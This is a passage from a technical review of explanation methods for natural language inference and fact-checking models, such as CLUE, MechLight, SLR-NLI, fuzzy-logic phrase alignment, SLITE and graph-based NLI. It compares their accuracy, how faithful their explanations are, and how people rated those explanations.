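3. Ask GPT-4o to read the whole input and label each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
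4. Put the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into a prompt. The fact-checking model then gives its verdict and explains its uncertainty.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while the model writes. In 100 attention heads, this version multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and then rescales the weights. To choose the heads, the researchers switched off each head in turn and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed.

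CLUE's labels are coarser than SpanEx's. "Agree" can cover both synonyms and hypernyms, and it doesn't show which phrase is more general, although that can decide between entailment and neutral. CLUE also has no label for a dangler. If the evidence is "Two women are running" and the claim is "Two women are running for a bus", CLUE could list two pairs that agree and omit "for a bus", which the evidence doesn't support. The researchers limit CLUE to uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence and name insufficient evidence among the sources they leave out.

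### Do the explanations track the model's uncertainty?

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 examples each from HealthVer, which contains health claims, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. They made 12 versions of each example by inserting random adjectives or adverbs. For each version, they recorded how much the model's uncertainty changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A positive correlation means that explanations tend to mention the words that change the model's uncertainty more.

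The baseline is a prompt that asks the same model to find the three most influential span pairs itself.

| Model and dataset | Prompt only | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
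| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improves on the baseline in every row, but the correlations are very weak. The highest, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The researchers interpret each 0.01 of correlation as roughly one percentage point in the chance that an explanation mentions an influential word. This assumes explanations mention about half of the inserted words, and the effect would be smaller if mentions were rare. With steering, four of the six correlations are significant at the 1% level, but the test treats the 12 versions of an example as independent.

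The baseline score is sometimes positive. On HealthVer, it was 0.12 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason before answering, while CLUE with steering scored 0.18. With three pieces of evidence instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 with the prompt alone and 0.13 with steering. CLUE still helped in both cases, but changing the model or adding evidence affected the scores at least as much.

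The written explanations often left out pairs they were supposed to discuss and added others. In the six main settings, they covered 8% to 44% of the supplied pairs, and 20% to 83% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied. Steering improved coverage in all six settings. For the reasoning model, coverage rose to 67%, but 64% of the pairs it mentioned still had not been supplied.

### Labelling errors and human ratings

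The researchers checked 150 extracted pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 129 of them correctly (86%). In 12 of the 21 errors, it called a pair unrelated when the phrases agreed, usually because the extraction had cut one of them short. Of the 150 pairs, 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", or "is not". Better extraction would probably improve the labels too. Some errors reached readers, since the explanations mentioned 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs.

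Qwen2.5-14B can replace GPT-4o for the labelling, though the correlation with steering then falls from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer and from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID. The fact-checking model has to be open because CLUE uses its attention weights.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the baseline and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. The study reports that they ranked a CLUE explanation first 67–78% of the time, and 68% of the time for overall quality. With two of the three explanations coming from CLUE, random rankings would give 67%.

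The average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst, show how small the differences were:

| Criterion | Prompt only | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Raters also agreed little on overall quality. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was between 0.002 and 0.158. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

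### Naming a relation is not the same as using it

Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether the fact-checking model used the relations they describe. GPT-4o bases its labels on the text, so it would call "girl" and "boy" a disagreement whether or not the fact-checking model had compared the two words. The correlation test doesn't show this either, because it only checks which words an explanation mentions. The weaker results with Qwen's labels suggest that labels influence the written explanation, but the explanation comes after the verdict, so these results don't show that the relations affected the verdict.

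The extraction step has the same weakness in generative models as in BERT. A generative model computes its verdict from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so last-layer attention between a word in the claim and a word in the evidence cannot affect the verdict.

A direct test would change the relation between two phrases and keep the rest of the input the same, as the controlled tests of antonyms and hypernyms do. For example, replacing "a girl" with "a boy" in the evidence should change the pair's label from "disagree" to "agree". If the model's verdict and uncertainty did not change, the relation probably had little influence on them.

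### Can attention show which text a model used?

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) create cases in which the source of the answer is known, so that the right explanation is known too. In one example, a model asked for the headquarters of the football club Newport County would answer "Newport" from memory, but the prompt contains a passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Other prompts contain two passages with different answers.

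The study compares four ways of scoring words on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time and measures the effect on the answer.
- Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each token.
- The attention method chooses one last-layer head, as SpanEx does, and uses its attention from the position where the model generates the answer.
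- MechLight, the researchers' own method, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one, and uses that head's attention.

The first test measured how well the five highest scores in the passage show whether the model used the passage or its memory. When the two conflicted, feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight about 17%, and integrated gradients and the attention method about 9%. With two passages, MechLight was best at showing which one the model had used, removing about 25% of the uncertainty, compared with 18% for feature ablation.

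The attention method was also the worst at finding the answer word. The researchers scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the answer's rank, so a method that always ranked it first would score 1. With two passages, MechLight scored 0.526, integrated gradients 0.436 and the attention method 0.162. All four methods did worse on long passages. The two attention-based methods were biased towards the first passage, and the other two towards the second.

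MechLight has an advantage in this comparison because it receives both candidate answers and chooses its head according to which one the model gave. Its scores may partly reflect that choice. The plain attention method doesn't have this advantage, and it did badly even though its weights come from the position that produces the answer. The weights behind SpanEx and CLUE pairs are less directly linked to the prediction.

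Sun and colleagues' results make it risky to assume that a high attention score identifies the text a model used, especially in long evidence. But they scored single words in question answering, so the results don't prove that attention-based span pairs are wrong. MechLight could also help repair SpanEx's method, because it considers heads in every layer and calculates each head's contribution with the model's own output matrix. This calculation avoids SpanEx's mistaken assumption that each slice of the final vector belongs to one head. To produce span pairs, MechLight would need a way to score links between two parts of the input.

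### Labelling each part of the hypothesis

The gap between naming and using a relation narrows if a model has to calculate its answer from phrase labels. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, do this with a system called SLR-NLI. It splits the hypothesis after each noun phrase. For example, a hypothesis about a surfer becomes "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". BERT reads the premise with one span at a time, with the rest of the hypothesis hidden, and the system applies three rules:

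1. If any span contradicts the premise, the answer is contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any span is neutral, the answer is neutral.
3. Otherwise, the answer is entailment.

In the surfer example, the premise doesn't mention a surfboard, so "carrying a surfboard" is neutral and makes the whole hypothesis neutral, much as a dangler does in SpanEx. But "neutral" is broader than "dangler" because it would also cover a hypothesis phrase whose hypernym is in the premise.

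SNLI has no labels for spans, so the system learns them from the sentence labels. Each span gets a score from 0 to 1 for contradiction and another for neutral, and a score above 0.5 counts as a yes. Part of the training objective is

(highest span score − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the sentence pair has the label in question and 0 if it doesn't. For an entailment, this pushes every score towards 0. For a contradiction, it requires at least one high contradiction score. The neutral scores get no training on contradictions, because a contradictory hypothesis may or may not also contain unsupported details.

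SLR-NLI scored 90.33% on SNLI, compared with 90.77% for ordinary BERT. Stacey and colleagues compared its span labels with the words people had highlighted in e-SNLI, and 84.75% matched. Occasionally hiding the longer spans during training raised the match rate to 87.91% without changing accuracy on whole sentences, so sentence accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the span labels.

The span labels also exposed some mistakes. For example, when a premise described a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, the model treated "a man" as entailed. An ordinary classifier could make the same assumption, but its output wouldn't show it.

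Because of the rules, we know for certain which spans produced the answer, but not why each span got its label. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a span label is no easier to interpret than any other neural network's output and may depend on a shortcut. SLR-NLI also compares each span with the whole premise, so it doesn't identify the premise phrase that matters.

Negation is a likely problem for the rules. "No one ate dinner" entails "No one ate a French dinner", but it contradicts the span "ate a French dinner" on its own. One such span is enough for the system to predict "contradiction".

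### Phrase pairs and fuzzy logic

*Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) labels pairs of phrases instead. Its system aligns two phrases if each is the other's closest match by vector similarity. It pairs every remaining phrase with an "empty" token, so it is one of the few methods that explicitly handle danglers. A small network then gives each pair a probability of entailment (E), contradiction (C) and neutral (N).

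Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of true and false, combines the pairs into scores for the whole sentence:

- *S*(E) is the geometric mean of *P*(E) over all pairs, so one low value pulls it down.
- *S*(C) is the highest *P*(C) of any aligned pair. Unaligned phrases don't count, since missing information cannot contradict anything.
- *S*(N) is the highest *P*(N) of any pair, multiplied by 1 − *S*(C).

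Dividing each score by the total of all three gives the final probabilities. The next table applies the formulas to "Two women are running" and "Two women are running for a bus", with invented probabilities:

| Pair | *P*(E) | *P*(C) | *P*(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two women / two women | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| are running / are running | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| empty / for a bus | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

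The entailment score is (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.356, the contradiction score is 0.02, and the neutral score is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. The unmatched phrase makes neutral the most likely label, with a probability of 0.70 after dividing its score by the total of 1.258.

This approach loses more accuracy. Stacey and colleagues list the system at 84.53% on SNLI, about six points below BERT. They also list a 2022 system by Feng and colleagues that assigns one of seven logical relations to each hypothesis span and reaches 87.8%. These seven relations are closer to SpanEx's labels than the three NLI labels are.

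Wu and colleagues represent each phrase with two vectors, one for the phrase alone and one that includes information from the full sentence. The second vector helps the system predict the sentence label, but it weakens the explanation because the label for the pair "two women" and "two men" could partly reflect other words in the sentences, such as "running" and "walking".

### Predicting entailment from a list of relations

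*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (September 2026) replaces the neural classifier with a much simpler one. Its system, SLITE, extracts the nouns and verbs of both sentences and their modifiers. It then looks up their relations in ConceptNet and sorts the hypothesis items into the four groups that Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez used in their prompts.

SLITE turns the groups and some measures of word similarity into 17 numbers. One rises with the share of hypothesis items that are equivalent or more general, but drops to zero if there is any opposite. Logistic regression then predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers.

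SLITE's accuracy was 83% on SICK, an NLI dataset of simple sentences, while Stacey and colleagues report 85.5% for BERT. Without the neutral examples, SLITE reached 96% and RoBERTa 98%. The study doesn't test SLITE on SNLI, whose sentence pairs differ in more ways.

The eight numbers based most directly on word relations matter most for contradictions. Without them, F1 for contradiction fell from 0.81 to 0.66, while F1 for entailment fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. This is good evidence that SLITE uses opposition, since the classifier has no access to the text. The other nine numbers are harder to interpret. They include the entropy of a table of word similarities after certain groups are removed, which would mean little to most users.

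SLITE also depends on what ConceptNet contains. In one example, the premise describes a woman putting away an instrument, and the hypothesis says she is playing it. SLITE predicted "entailment" with a probability of 0.995 because it found no relation showing that the two actions exclude each other.

### Replacing the sentences with graphs

*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret et al., 2026) keeps a neural classifier but does not give it the sentences. One language model splits each sentence into atomic propositions, each stating a single fact. A second model converts these into triples such as "girl CapableOf play", using 28 relations from ConceptNet. The system then adds ConceptNet facts that might connect the two sentences. A third model, with 0.8 billion parameters, predicts the label from the triples alone.

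The researchers compared this system's accuracy with that of the same model trained on the original text, and called the difference the "price of interpretability". ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty.

| Test | Graphs | Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.7% | 91.6% | 1.9 points |
| ANLI, round 1 | 56.5% | 70.4% | 13.9 points |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.2% | 57.2% | 11.0 points |
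| ANLI, round 3 | 46.3% | 55.3% | 9.0 points |

The SNLI difference is uncertain because the text model was trained only once. The larger gap on ANLI seems to come from information the triples leave out. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" become identical, and none of the 28 relations can express "taller than" or "at least three". Adding about 600,000 training examples improved ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points on average.

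Boufouss and colleagues argue that a person can check every triple and trace a wrong answer to a particular line, but they haven't yet tested this with people. The classifier is still a neural network, so the triples show what information it received but not how it combined that information.

In one of their examples, the premise is about two girls playing soccer in a park, and the hypothesis is "The children are outdoors". ConceptNet supplies "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors", which together seem to justify the entailment. But on SNLI as a whole, the system scored 89.5% without added ConceptNet facts and 89.2% with them. The classifier may already have learned in pre-training that girls are children, or it may treat general words such as "child" in the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. Deleting "girl IsA child" from the input and rerunning the classifier would show whether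 this answer depended on it.
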